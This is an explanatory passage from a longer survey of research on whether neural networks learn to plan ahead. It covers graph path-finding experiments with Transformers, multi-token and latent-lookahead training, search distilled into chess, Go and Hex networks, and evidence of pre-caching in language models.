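### Whether larger models learn to search

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) studied more varied graphs, in which paths can branch and rejoin. The model had to name the next node on a path to the goal. In randomly generated graphs the goal is usually only one or two steps away, so they provide little training in deeper search. The researchers therefore built a balanced training set, with equal numbers of problems at each search depth and no useful shortcuts.

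A six-layer Transformer trained on 883 million of these examples was almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes. Saparov and colleagues examined its internal computation and found that, for each node, the network stored the set of other nodes reachable from it. The network merged these sets from layer to layer, so the distance they covered could roughly double with each layer. It searched from all nodes in parallel, without writing out intermediate steps. When trained on depths up to 12, it also handled depths 13 and 14, but nothing deeper.

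This counts against any general claim that predicting one token can't teach search. (The network could use information from every position, as Frydenlund's successful model could, though models restricted to earlier positions scaled similarly.) But with the number of layers fixed, the share of training runs that learned the task fell to nearly zero as the graphs grew. Adding parameters didn't help. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models reached a mediocre solution sooner, but a model's size had no clear relation to the amount of training it needed to reach a good one.

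Writing out the search helped partly. Models that predicted the next move of a step-by-step search needed only a few layers, but they too struggled on bigger graphs. Larger models learned from fewer examples, but each example took more computation, so they didn't use less computation overall.

These results support the worry that scale alone won't produce lookahead, but the networks were tiny and learned only graphs. The researchers acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently. Current language models also start with broad knowledge and often write long reasoning, so this experiment can't show what they learn.

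### When the graph is already in the weights

The path-star puzzle becomes much easier if the graph never changes. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models on the individual edges of one huge graph until its structure was stored in the weights. The prompt contained only a goal, and the models had to produce the path to it from the centre. They were tested on arms whose edges they had learned but whose full paths they had never seen.

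Standard next-token training now worked on paths of up to ten steps. It worked even when the researchers trained only on the first node of each path, a setting in which GPT-2 Large had performed at chance. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, training on examples from 75% of the arms gave 100% accuracy on the remaining arms in the best cases, whereas guessing among thousands of arms would almost never succeed.

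The way the network stored the edges explains this. Each node has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network. During training, embeddings from the same arm moved closer together, even those of the first and last nodes, which never appeared together as an edge. The network could then find the right arm in one step, by picking the neighbour of the centre whose embedding was closest to the goal's. The same arrangement emerged when the models trained only on edges, without paths. When the researchers kept the embeddings fixed, the models failed to learn the multi-step task.

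So a choice that seems to need ten lookups can become one step if training has already organised the relevant facts. This is called amortisation, and it narrows the original claim considerably, because it means next-token training can get the difficult first token right without help from later ones. It doesn't help with the original puzzle, where every example is a new graph and there is nothing to organise in advance. The researchers also had to train on each edge in both directions for their large graphs, and they note that evidence for this kind of reasoning in natural language is mixed.

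### Training objectives that reach further ahead

Instead of changing the examples, developers can change what the network has to predict. In multi-token prediction, the network predicts several upcoming tokens from the same position. If $p_m$ is its prediction for the token $m$ places ahead, training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\log p_m(x_{t+m}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

where $T$ is the length of the text. With $k=1$ this is ordinary next-token training. A common version, which *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) describes, keeps the next-token objective, adds output modules ("heads") for the later tokens, and uses a coefficient to set how much their errors count.

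In the five-arm example, training the network to predict two tokens ahead gives it easier cases that the original puzzle lacks. After 55, it has to predict 62 without being given 19, and the quickest way is to look up the node before the goal. At the start node, it has to predict 19, which is two lookups back from the goal. Finding the crucial first node, 55, then takes only one more lookup.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models to find five-node paths on two-arm graphs. After half a million examples, models trained to predict the next two tokens got every path right, while models trained to predict only the next one stayed at 50%. The models wrote one token at a time during testing, so the benefit came entirely from training. The researchers explained this benefit using a simplified two-layer network, in which the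 extra prediction taught the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer then found the node before it.

They also tried trees that branch at every step, where copying the next edge doesn't work. Next-token training improved with more data on these trees, but multi-token training still did better in most settings, so blocking the shortcut explains only part of its advantage. Gains on other puzzles varied a lot. Accuracy on 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% with seven tokens predicted at once. On Countdown, which asks for a calculation that reaches a target number, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

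Developers have also used multi-token prediction in full-size language models. Gloeckle and colleagues, who proposed the version with separate heads in 2024, trained a 13-billion-parameter model that beat its next-token counterpart by 12–17% on two coding tests, according to *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025). DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-V2 use the technique as well, but their adoption isn't strong evidence that it teaches planning, because DeepSeek-V3 uses it to generate text faster, as *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) points out. The main drawback is size. Each additional future token needs its own head, and *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) notes that the heads' parameters grow in proportion to the number of tokens predicted. A developer who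 wants only the training benefit can discard the extra heads afterwards.

Separate heads can also miss how tokens depend on each other. If a text is equally likely to continue with "red apple" or "green pear", one head can give each colour a probability of one half, and another head can do the same for each fruit, without the network recording which colour goes with which fruit.

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model whose training forces it to represent such connections. One part of the model reads the beginning of a text and another reads the end backwards. The model uses both to predict the token after the beginning and the token before the end. Hu and colleagues proved that if a network does this perfectly, its encoding of the beginning must contain everything relevant to the whole continuation, which perfect next-token or multi-token prediction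 doesn't guarantee.

Their model solved path-star graphs with five arms, and graphs with two arms and 20-node paths. Standard training and teacherless training both failed on these, although every other method received at least as much computation. Removing either the backward reader or the prediction of the previous token reduced performance to the level of guessing. When the model generates text, it uses a fixed, precomputed value in place of the missing ending, so it's about the same size as an ordinary Transformer. Training is more demanding because it covers pairs of beginnings and endings. A text of 1,000 tokens has roughly 500,000 such pairs, though storing intermediate results avoids most of the repeated work. Hu and colleagues left open how well the model performs at larger scale.

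Latent lookahead also uses extra computation during writing. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, in which the network feeds its own hidden states back into the context for several steps before it chooses a token. Training pushes each state to predict one of the upcoming tokens, and later states can revise earlier ones. In a Sudoku, for example, a number further along the row can rule out one of two candidates for the first empty cell.

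| Task | Next-token training | Extra blank tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Graph questions (ProsQA) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The blank tokens gave the network more positions to compute with but didn't train it to predict the future, and they helped less. Extra depth doesn't explain the gain either, since a 32-layer model reached 80% on the small Sudokus, while a two-layer model with latent lookahead reached 93.5%. The maze result is weak because three percentage points on about 200 test mazes is a difference of about six mazes.

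Latent lookahead slows training because its steps have to run one after another. For 9×9 Sudokus, the method used 70 steps, so each training update took 71 forward passes instead of one. When Noci and colleagues added the method to two existing language models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, results on mathematics and logic were mixed and roughly matched ordinary training. It seemed difficult to train the existing models to look ahead this way.

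### Reinforcement learning as pressure to plan

Many language models are later trained with reinforcement learning, which doesn't reveal the correct answer as they write. The model produces complete answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the choices in high-scoring answers more likely. A model that picks an arm at random and follows it correctly would be rewarded one time in five, and it could improve only by choosing the right arm more often. This suggests that reinforcement learning could restore the pressure to plan that teacher forcing removes.

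The path-star results suggest that, without written reasoning, reinforcement learning would probably fail on the original puzzle too. It would reward the model for looking ahead but wouldn't provide easier steps for learning how. Once a model follows edges perfectly, its reward depends entirely on the first node, and the reward shows only whether that node was right. GPT-2 Large had more information than this when it trained on the correct first nodes, and it still did no better than chance.

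Written reasoning could provide those steps. A model could first write 31, 62, 19, 55, then reverse the list. The reversed-answer experiment shows that models easily learn each of the lookups this requires. Reinforcement learning can reward this strategy only if the model sometimes tries it. In one of Frydenlund's experiments, models had to list the nodes of the correct arm in any order before answering, and they failed to discover the easier backward order. But those models had not been trained on ordinary text. A model trained on many worked solutions is more likely to try working backwards on its own.

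The evidence for the hypothesis is indirect. Frydenlund showed that a model can learn better when random nodes replace earlier answer tokens, so that it can't rely on them, but training still supplied the correct path as the target. Rewards for correct answers may also explain why earlier mistakes didn't disrupt the Qwen3 reasoning models in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, but that task gave the models the plan. None of the path-star experiments used reinforcement learning. A direct test would train matched models with and without it on the same graphs, then change only the goal and check whether the first node each model chooses switches to the arm that leads to the new goal.

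## Replacing search with a trained network: the evidence from chess and other board games

The path-star experiments tested whether training on correct answers can teach a network to look ahead. Board games allow a more ambitious test. A search program can work out good moves during training, and a network can then learn to produce similar moves without searching. If that works well enough, most of the lookahead happens once, during training, instead of at every move.

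Games also make it unusually easy to isolate the effect of search. A modern chess or Go program often combines a neural network that judges positions with a search program that uses those judgements to explore possible continuations. Researchers can switch off the search, let the same network pick the moves, and measure how much weaker the play becomes. The rules are exact, and there are so many possible positions that most games soon reach ones that aren't in the training data, so a network can't play well just by memorising answers.

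Researchers usually measure playing strength in Elo points, which they calculate from the results of games. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, its expected score per game (counting a draw as half a win) is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. Ratings can be compared only within one pool of players, so a player rated 3,000 in one tournament may be weaker than a player rated 2,500 in another.

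### How a network learns from a search program

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post by Beren Millidge, borrows a distinction from Bayesian statistics that fits this case well. A direct optimiser works on the problem in front of it, by assessing possible actions and choosing the best. An amortised optimiser learns a function from problems to solutions. In a game, let $Q(s,a)$ be a search program's estimate of how good move $a$ is in position $s$. Direct optimisation computes

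$$a^*(s)=\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

again for every new position. Amortised optimisation instead adjusts the weights $w$ of a network $f_w$ to minimise its errors on a set $D$ of training positions:

$$\min_w \sum_{s\in D}\text{loss}\big(f_w(s),\,a^*(s)\big)$$

After training, the network gives its answer in one forward pass. Transferring search results into a network this way is a form of distillation. The sum covers only the positions in $D$, so the formula does not constrain the network's output for other positions.

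The search program in most of these experiments is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves that have done well so far or that the program has rarely tried. When it reaches a position outside the tree, the program estimates who will win, using either a network or random play to the end of the game. It then updates the record of every move on the path. After the last simulation, the program usually plays the move it tried most often from the current position.

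Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, describe a training loop called Expert Iteration. A network (the apprentice) plays against itself, and a search program (the expert) finds better moves for positions from those games. The network trains on those moves and then guides the expert's next round of searches, so each improves the other.

They tested the imitation step on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The expert ran 10,000 simulations per move on a 9×9 board. One network learned to predict the expert's move. Another learned to predict the proportion of simulations that went through each move, which also indicates when two moves are about equally good. Both networks failed to predict the expert's move about 47% of the time, but the second was 50 Elo points stronger, presumably because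 its mistakes were less serious. Accuracy at predicting the expert's move is therefore an imperfect guide to playing strength, since harmless substitutions and blunders count equally as errors.

Anthony and colleagues then added three batches of 100,000 positions that the network itself had reached, which raised its rating by another 120 points. The final network won 87 of 162 games against the search program it had learned from, using a single forward pass where that program used 10,000 simulations.

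The trained network could replace that program's search, which had no network to guide it. But when Anthony and colleagues used the network to direct the same kind of search, the combination beat the original program in 97% of games.

### AlphaGo Zero with its search switched off

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind (2017) announced in October of that year, learned in a similar loop, starting from random play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how its network outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move and a prediction $v$ of the winner. At every move of its practice games, a search of 1,600 simulations produced improved probabilities $\pi_a$, and the end of the game supplied the actual winner $z$. Training minimised

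$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term teaches the network to predict the result, and the second teaches it to reproduce the search.

The largest version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues entered it in a tournament twice, once with search and five seconds of thinking time per move, and once as a raw network that played its most probable move. It reached 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without. Under the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000, although the formula is unreliable for gaps that large.

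The raw network was still strong, finishing only 89 points behind the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 using search and 176 graphics processors. So the trained network without search was roughly as strong as an earlier generation's network and search together. It couldn't match the same network with search, because every improvement in the network also improves the search it guides.

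AlphaGo Zero's slow progress on ladders suggests which knowledge is hard for a network to absorb. A ladder is a forced capturing sequence that can run across the whole Go board. Human beginners learn early to follow one move by move, but AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders much later in training than Silver and colleagues expected. Tracing a ladder step by step is easy, but a network that has to judge it without playing out the moves must combine information from distant parts of the board.

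### Chess without a search program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a network to reproduce the results of a search program. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which at 50 milliseconds each would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

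Their largest network is a Transformer with 270 million parameters. It receives a position and one candidate move, and predicts which of 128 bands the winning chance falls into. To choose a move, a small program runs the network on every legal move, typically about 30, and plays the one with the highest expected value. The program compares the available moves but does not explore the opponent's replies.

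The network reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against human players on Lichess. It played in a tournament with AlphaZero (the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess) and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas. The researchers tested each of those two programs using its network's direct choice of move, using its network's rating of the position after each legal move, and as the full system with 400 simulations.

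| Player | Network picks a move directly | Network rates every legal move | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| 270M Transformer | – | 2,299 | – |
| Stockfish, as used for training | – | – | 2,711 |

Search made each network at least 440 Elo points stronger than the better of its two ways of playing without search. The Transformer finished 412 points behind its teacher, equivalent to scoring about 9% in games between them. It solved 95.4% of chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search, although AlphaZero was 171 points stronger in the tournament. A puzzle requires only a few correct moves, but a player can blunder on any of the dozens of moves in a full game. Strong players who reviewed the Transformer's games found that in most of its losses to other programs, it lost because of one tactical mistake.

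Tactical mistakes may partly explain why the same network reached only 2,299 on Lichess against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues mention two other possible reasons: humans and programs mostly play in separate pools, so their ratings may not be comparable, and humans tend to resign in lost positions where a program would play on.

Size and data both helped. The tournament rating rose from 2,025 with 9 million parameters to 2,259 with 136 million, but by only 40 more points when the size doubled. With training data from just 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, fitting the training positions at the expense of new ones. With 100,000 games, they no longer overfit. Giving Stockfish ten times longer to produce each estimate didn't improve a 9-million-parameter network trained on those estimates, so at that size the network limited performance, rather than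 the quality of the estimates. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether more scale would close the remaining gap.

The network receives only the current position, not the earlier ones, so it can't detect when a move will repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. The researchers added a check for moves that would immediately allow such a draw, but the network still couldn't plan to avoid a repetition further ahead.

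The other failure occurred in won positions. The training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, whether it took three moves or ten. When several moves tied for the top score, the network could start one winning plan, switch to another on the next turn, and eventually draw or lose. So when its five best moves all scored above 99%, the researchers let Stockfish confirm the scores and choose among those moves. The published ratings include this help, so they depend in small part on a search program.

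Later networks fixed some of this or raised the level of play. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, describes Chessformer, a Transformer modified for chess. According to Ruoss and colleagues, Chessformers of similar size beat their own networks with less computation. In one example, a 240-million-parameter version finds the only drawing move, which sets up a fortress, a defensive arrangement the stronger side can't break. Whether a fortress will hold depends on what can happen many moves later, but a few selected positions can't show how reliably the network judges this.

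Architecture seems to matter for such long-range judgements. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that Leela's earlier convolutional networks passed information between neighbouring squares, so they tended to miss ideas involving distant squares. Matovic's *Lc0 Blog Post* quotes the team's estimate that its best Transformer was nearly 300 Elo points stronger than its best convolutional network when both played without search. The better design therefore provided a large part of the strength that search used to add.

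### The price of removing search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra training is needed to replace search. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He then varied the size of the search tree that saved networks used during play on the largest board, from 1 position to 512. With ten times as much training computation, a network could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the computation during play. This tradeoff held down to a tree with a single position, which means no search.

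Suppose a network needs to search a tree of 512 positions to reach a certain level of play. Training the same network for longer doesn't change the computation needed to evaluate each position. With ten times the training, it would need about 34 positions, and with a hundred times, two or three. Removing the search entirely would take about 200 times the original training.

Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how much the network will play. If the original training used compute $T$, ten times the training uses an extra $9T$ and saves 14/15 of all later compute for search. The total compute is lower once the original network would have used more than about $9.6T$ on search. A program that plays millions of games could easily pass that point, but one that analyses a single difficult position wouldn't.

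Jones was surprised by the exchange rate because search during play had seemed to need much less computation than training. He suggests that search has to find a good answer for only one position, while training has to improve the network across all the positions it might meet. The comparison also doesn't fully separate search from learning, because his networks learned from games in which every move used a 64-position search, so more training meant more search during training. The games were small, and the best networks played them perfectly, but the computation needed for perfect play grew sevenfold with each step up in board size.

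*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separated the uses of search more directly. The researchers studied MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns to predict the results of its actions and searches through those predictions. They removed search from different stages and tested the system on eight tasks, including Go on a 9×9 board, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), video games and the control of simulated bodies. They scaled scores so that random play counted as 0% and the full system as 100%.

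A version that looked only one step ahead during training, and didn't search when tested, had a median score of 46.7%. Using deeper search only to work out what the network should learn raised this to 68.5%. Using it only to choose actions during training, so that the network learned from better games, gave 66.7%. Doing both gave 90.3% without any search at test time, so most of the benefit of planning came from using it during training.

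The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing itself upright. Search during the test was important in both. Hamrick and colleagues also found that the search used in training could often be shallow. Looking two steps ahead was enough for reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban, which suggests that some popular tests of planning require less planning than they appear to.

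### What search still adds to a language model that plays well

Unlike language models, these networks output moves or values. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained something closer to a language model, a 2.7-billion-parameter Transformer that has the architecture of Google's Gemini models and learned from games written as text. Given a board, it writes candidate moves with estimated winning chances, then its chosen move. It plays chess about as well as Ruoss and colleagues' network, and it can finish won games without help from Stockfish because its training included the engine's preferred move.

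The model can also write the board that results from a move. In the external version, a tree search program uses the model to list legal moves, update the board and judge positions. Hex was the only game in which a conventional game program supplied the rules. The table gives Elo ratings, which are comparable only within a column. In the first row, the model plays the move with the highest average winning chance, as the search versions do. In the second, it compares moves by their single most likely winning chance, which is a slightly weaker method.

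| Search | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, average value | 1,367 | 1,278 | – | – |
| None, most likely value | 1,317 | 1,213 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 simulations | 1,435 | 1,377 | 342 | 884 |
| 500 simulations | 1,592 | 1,506 | 445 | 1,048 |
| 1,000 simulations | 1,633 | 1,561 | 499 | – |
| 2,000 simulations | 1,707 | 1,602 | – | – |

Search helped in every game, and the gains continued as far as the researchers tested. A model that already played chess at grandmaster level gained about 300 rating points. In Connect Four and Hex, a small part of the gain may come from the better scoring method, since the paper doesn't include a rating for those games that uses average values without search. A search with 2,000 simulations also calls the model about 2,000 times for one move, and Schultz and colleagues note that this would be too slow for the fast games on which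 the reference ratings are based.

In the internal version, the model writes the search itself. Schultz and colleagues turned search trees into text and trained the model to continue them, so it lists a few promising moves, follows each one a step or two further, compares the outcomes and decides. Its rating rose as it wrote larger trees. In one example, the model initially favoured a move to d6, then found the only winning move, a capture on g6, by writing out the search. The model learned this lookahead from a search program but still carries it out at every turn.

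The method needs a reliable way to evaluate positions, which programs like Stockfish provide for board games. Schultz and colleagues say it remains unclear how to build a good equivalent for general conversation. Their model has no conversational ability to lose, because it trained only on games.

### Lookahead inside a single forward pass

A network that plays without a search program might still look ahead, because learning from search results could teach it to do some of the searching in its layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for this in a 15-layer, 109-million-parameter Leela network that had learned from searches by an earlier version. The network has a separate hidden state for each square of the board, much as a language model has one for each token.

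The researchers chose positions where lookahead was likely. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that had a single winning first move, and kept the about 22,500 that a larger Leela network solved but a smaller, weaker one could not. In their main example, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the larger network looks ahead, its hidden state at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

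They tested this with a causal intervention, activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on the changed board and copied the hidden state of one square into a run on the original board. Patching the square where the player's *next* move would land, in the tenth layer, reduced the log-odds of the correct current move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle averaged 0.55.

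Other interventions traced how the information moves between squares through attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that move information between positions. One head in the twelfth layer often carried information from the square of the later move to the square of the present one. Setting that connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million in the network, cut the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow the movement patterns of particular pieces, such as rooks. When the later move was a rook move, blocking information from its landing square in the "rook heads" had an equally large effect in 60% of the puzzles tested, while blocking it in the heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network computes part of what a piece will do after it arrives.

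A probe could also predict the player's next move from the hidden states with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. This is weaker evidence than the interventions because the test used only puzzles that had one best line and that Leela had already solved. This selection also affects the other results, because the effects were weaker when the opponent replied on a different square from the one where the first move landed. The squares were the same in 83% of the chosen puzzles, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering.

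Jenner and colleagues claim that the network looks ahead along one line of play, but they didn't test whether it compares several. A sceptic could therefore argue that it only recognises familiar combinations. Training on search results would expose it to many forced sequences, and a pattern on the board might activate all the moves of a sequence together, much as an experienced player sees a standard checkmate at once. The interventions show that the later move affects the present choice, but not that the network found the sequence by trying moves or would have found an equally good sequence of an unfamiliar kind.

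*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) answers part of this objection. Cruz found that Leela's network can process information about the board up to seven moves ahead, using similar internal mechanisms at different distances, and saw evidence that it processes more than one possible sequence of moves. If the network compares the outcomes of those sequences, it does something closer to planning than Jenner and colleagues could show. But Cruz also found that the behaviour varies greatly from position to position, which fits a collection of learned skills at least as well as a general search procedure.

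Lookahead inside the network doesn't always decide the move either, even when it provides useful information about the future. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' analyses on "forgotten" puzzles, which the network gets wrong although it still gives the correct move some probability. The paper examines whether the lookahead mechanism fails on these puzzles or works normally but is outweighed by other influences on the output. It concludes that learned priors, meaning general preferences about moves from training, override the lookahead.

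The number of layers also limits how many steps of computation such a network can do in sequence. That number is the same for an obvious recapture and the hardest puzzle, whereas a search program can keep going for as long as the clock allows. Networks with a recurrent state, such as some that play Sokoban, can take extra internal steps before they act. In Ruoss and colleagues' experiments, among networks with equal numbers of parameters, those with two and four layers solved 55% and 41% of test puzzles, while those with 8 to 32 layers solved about 80%. Internal lookahead would produce this result, but recognising complicated patterns could also require the extra layers.

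### The positions that training has to cover

Distillation works when the training positions cover the kinds of position the network will be given later, even if they don't include the same positions. Only 1.3% of Ruoss and colleagues' puzzle positions appeared in their training data, and Schultz and colleagues' model had trained on almost none of the positions it faced between moves 20 and 50. Both models still played well because the new positions resembled the training positions in relevant ways.

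Chess960 keeps most of the rules of chess but shuffles the pieces on each player's back row before the game starts, so its positions look less like those of ordinary chess. The rating of Ruoss and colleagues' 9-million-parameter network fell from 2,054 in ordinary chess to 1,539 in Chess960. Schultz and colleagues included Chess960 in their model's training data. Their model was rated 1,367 in ordinary chess, almost the same as the 1,370 of Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, but it was 70 points ahead in Chess960. They suggest the extra training as a possible reason.

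The mix of positions in the training data also matters. Ruoss and colleagues normally removed duplicate positions. When they instead sampled positions as often as they occur in real games, which repeats common openings many times, the share of puzzles their test network solved fell from 83% to 50%. Even an enormous training set can consist mostly of easy, familiar positions. The training data also has to include positions that the network's own choices lead to, or the network can drift off course like the self-driving car that learned by imitation. For this reason, Anthony and colleagues collected extra Hex positions from the network's own games, although their 120-point gain came partly from having more data.

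Adding search back at test time doesn't fully make up for poor training coverage. Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes from a simplified Pac-Man game and tested it on mazes of a different kind. Even with a perfect simulator to search in, it scored well below what direct training on the new mazes would have achieved. The search relied on the network to propose moves and evaluate the resulting positions, and the network evaluated unfamiliar positions poorly. When the researchers replaced the guided search with one that tried every move in turn, performance collapsed, even in the environments where MuZero had trained. The wider search kept reaching positions that a good player would never enter, and the network had never learned to evaluate them correctly.

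## How much language models compute for later words

Jenner and colleagues' chess network used information about a later move to choose the present one. A language model might do something similar with words, and researchers can extract some of a model's later words from its present hidden states. The model may do extra computation for those later words, or the computation it does for the next word may happen to help with them too.

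Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, extracted later words from GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They copied a single hidden state from a text such as "Madison Square Garden is located in" into a separate run of the model on an unrelated prompt, then checked whether that run would produce "New York City". When they used a trained prompt and supplied the first token, such as "New", the run produced the correct next token more than 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple table of which tokens tend to follow which.

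The test used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably made the later tokens easier to predict. The method was also much more accurate when GPT-J was more confident. It predicted the token after the next one correctly 26% of the time when GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% of the time when that probability was above 90%.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

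A network that predicts "New" in the Madison Square Garden example has probably retrieved the fact that the arena is in New York City. "York" can then be extracted from the hidden state, though the network did no extra computation to put it there. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) use the term "breadcrumbs" for information that helps with both the present prediction and later ones. The alternative is pre-caching, in which the network computes something at the present position that only later tokens need.

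Pre-caching falls short of planning because a model can store an intermediate result for later without the result affecting the token it writes now. But pre-caching would show that the network does some of its work ahead of time, which is one way lookahead could happen inside the network.

It may seem odd that training on the next token could teach pre-caching at all. The reason is that later positions in a Transformer read the hidden states of earlier ones. If the model predicts the fiftieth token badly, training adjusts the computation at the fiftieth position, and also the computation at the tenth position that the fiftieth relied on. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss (the prediction error) at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the network's weights as used at position $i$. The weights are the same everywhere, but it helps to track each use separately. The gradient, which tells training how to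 change the weights, is then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve each position's own prediction, while those with $j>i$ change the computation at one position to improve later predictions, and so reward pre-caching. The $j>i$ terms help only if the later errors carry useful information, and in the path-star puzzle copying soon removes almost all of those errors.

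Wu and colleagues removed the terms with $j>i$, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model still learns to read earlier hidden states, but later errors don't change what earlier positions compute, so any useful information it reads from those states is a breadcrumb. The myopia gap is the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss an ordinary model can reach. A large gap means that pre-caching helps with the task.

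Wu and colleagues proved that myopic training leads to a myopic model under certain conditions. One condition is that the loss has a single lowest point, which isn't true of real neural networks, so the proof supports the method but doesn't guarantee that it works on them.

### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first checked that a Transformer can learn to pre-cache. At each position, their model received a random number $x$ and a switch. It only had to repeat $x$ when the switch was off, but had to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous numbers when the switch was on.

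The easy solution is to compute each sine when its number arrives, store it, and add up the stored values when the switch comes on, even though each sine is useless for the prediction at its own position. Without the stored sines, the model would have to compute all ten at once, which is hard for a network with only two layers.

The table shows the errors for different settings of the switch. A model that always answered zero would have an error of 1.26. The second column follows from how often the switch is on. For example, if it is on 1% of the time, the chance that it stays off for the next ten positions is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%.

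| Switch on | Chance that a stored sine is never used | Error, ordinary training | Error, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 3% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

With ordinary training, the model learned to store the sines even when it would never use nine out of ten of them. Myopic models did little better than always answering zero.

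The probe also gives good evidence here. Wu and colleagues used linear probes, which can only add up weighted values, and the correlation between $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ is practically zero. The probe couldn't have computed the sine from the raw number, so the network must have computed the sine that the probe found in the first layer's output.

A more familiar task, multiplication, gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. On products of a four-digit and an eight-digit number, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. Padding shorter numbers with extra zeros improved the ordinary model, apparently because it used the positions of the zeros for calculation. On products of two five-digit numbers, the myopic model's accuracy fell from 39% to 5% when the padding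 was longer. Training did not reward it for calculating anything at those positions, and the padding probably made the real digits harder to find.

### The myopia gap in ordinary text

Preparing for later words helped much less with natural language. Wu and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A third model, which could use only the current token, had a loss of 5.33.

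The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so a myopia gap of 0.12 means the myopic model typically gave the correct token a probability about 11% lower than the ordinary model did. Access to earlier tokens reduced the loss by 2.05 for the ordinary model and 1.93 for the myopic one, so breadcrumbs alone provided about 94% of the benefit.

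A small gap shows that a model could do nearly as well without pre-caching, but an ordinary model might still pre-cache a lot. Wu and colleagues trained another model that read its earlier hidden states from the frozen ordinary model and used its own computation only for the next token. If the ordinary model were giving up much accuracy on the next token to better predict later ones, the new model should have done clearly better. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

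The losses at different positions do suggest some preparation for later words. The myopic model was slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, because it could use all its computation to predict the next token. It fell behind as the passage went on and more earlier computation could have helped it.

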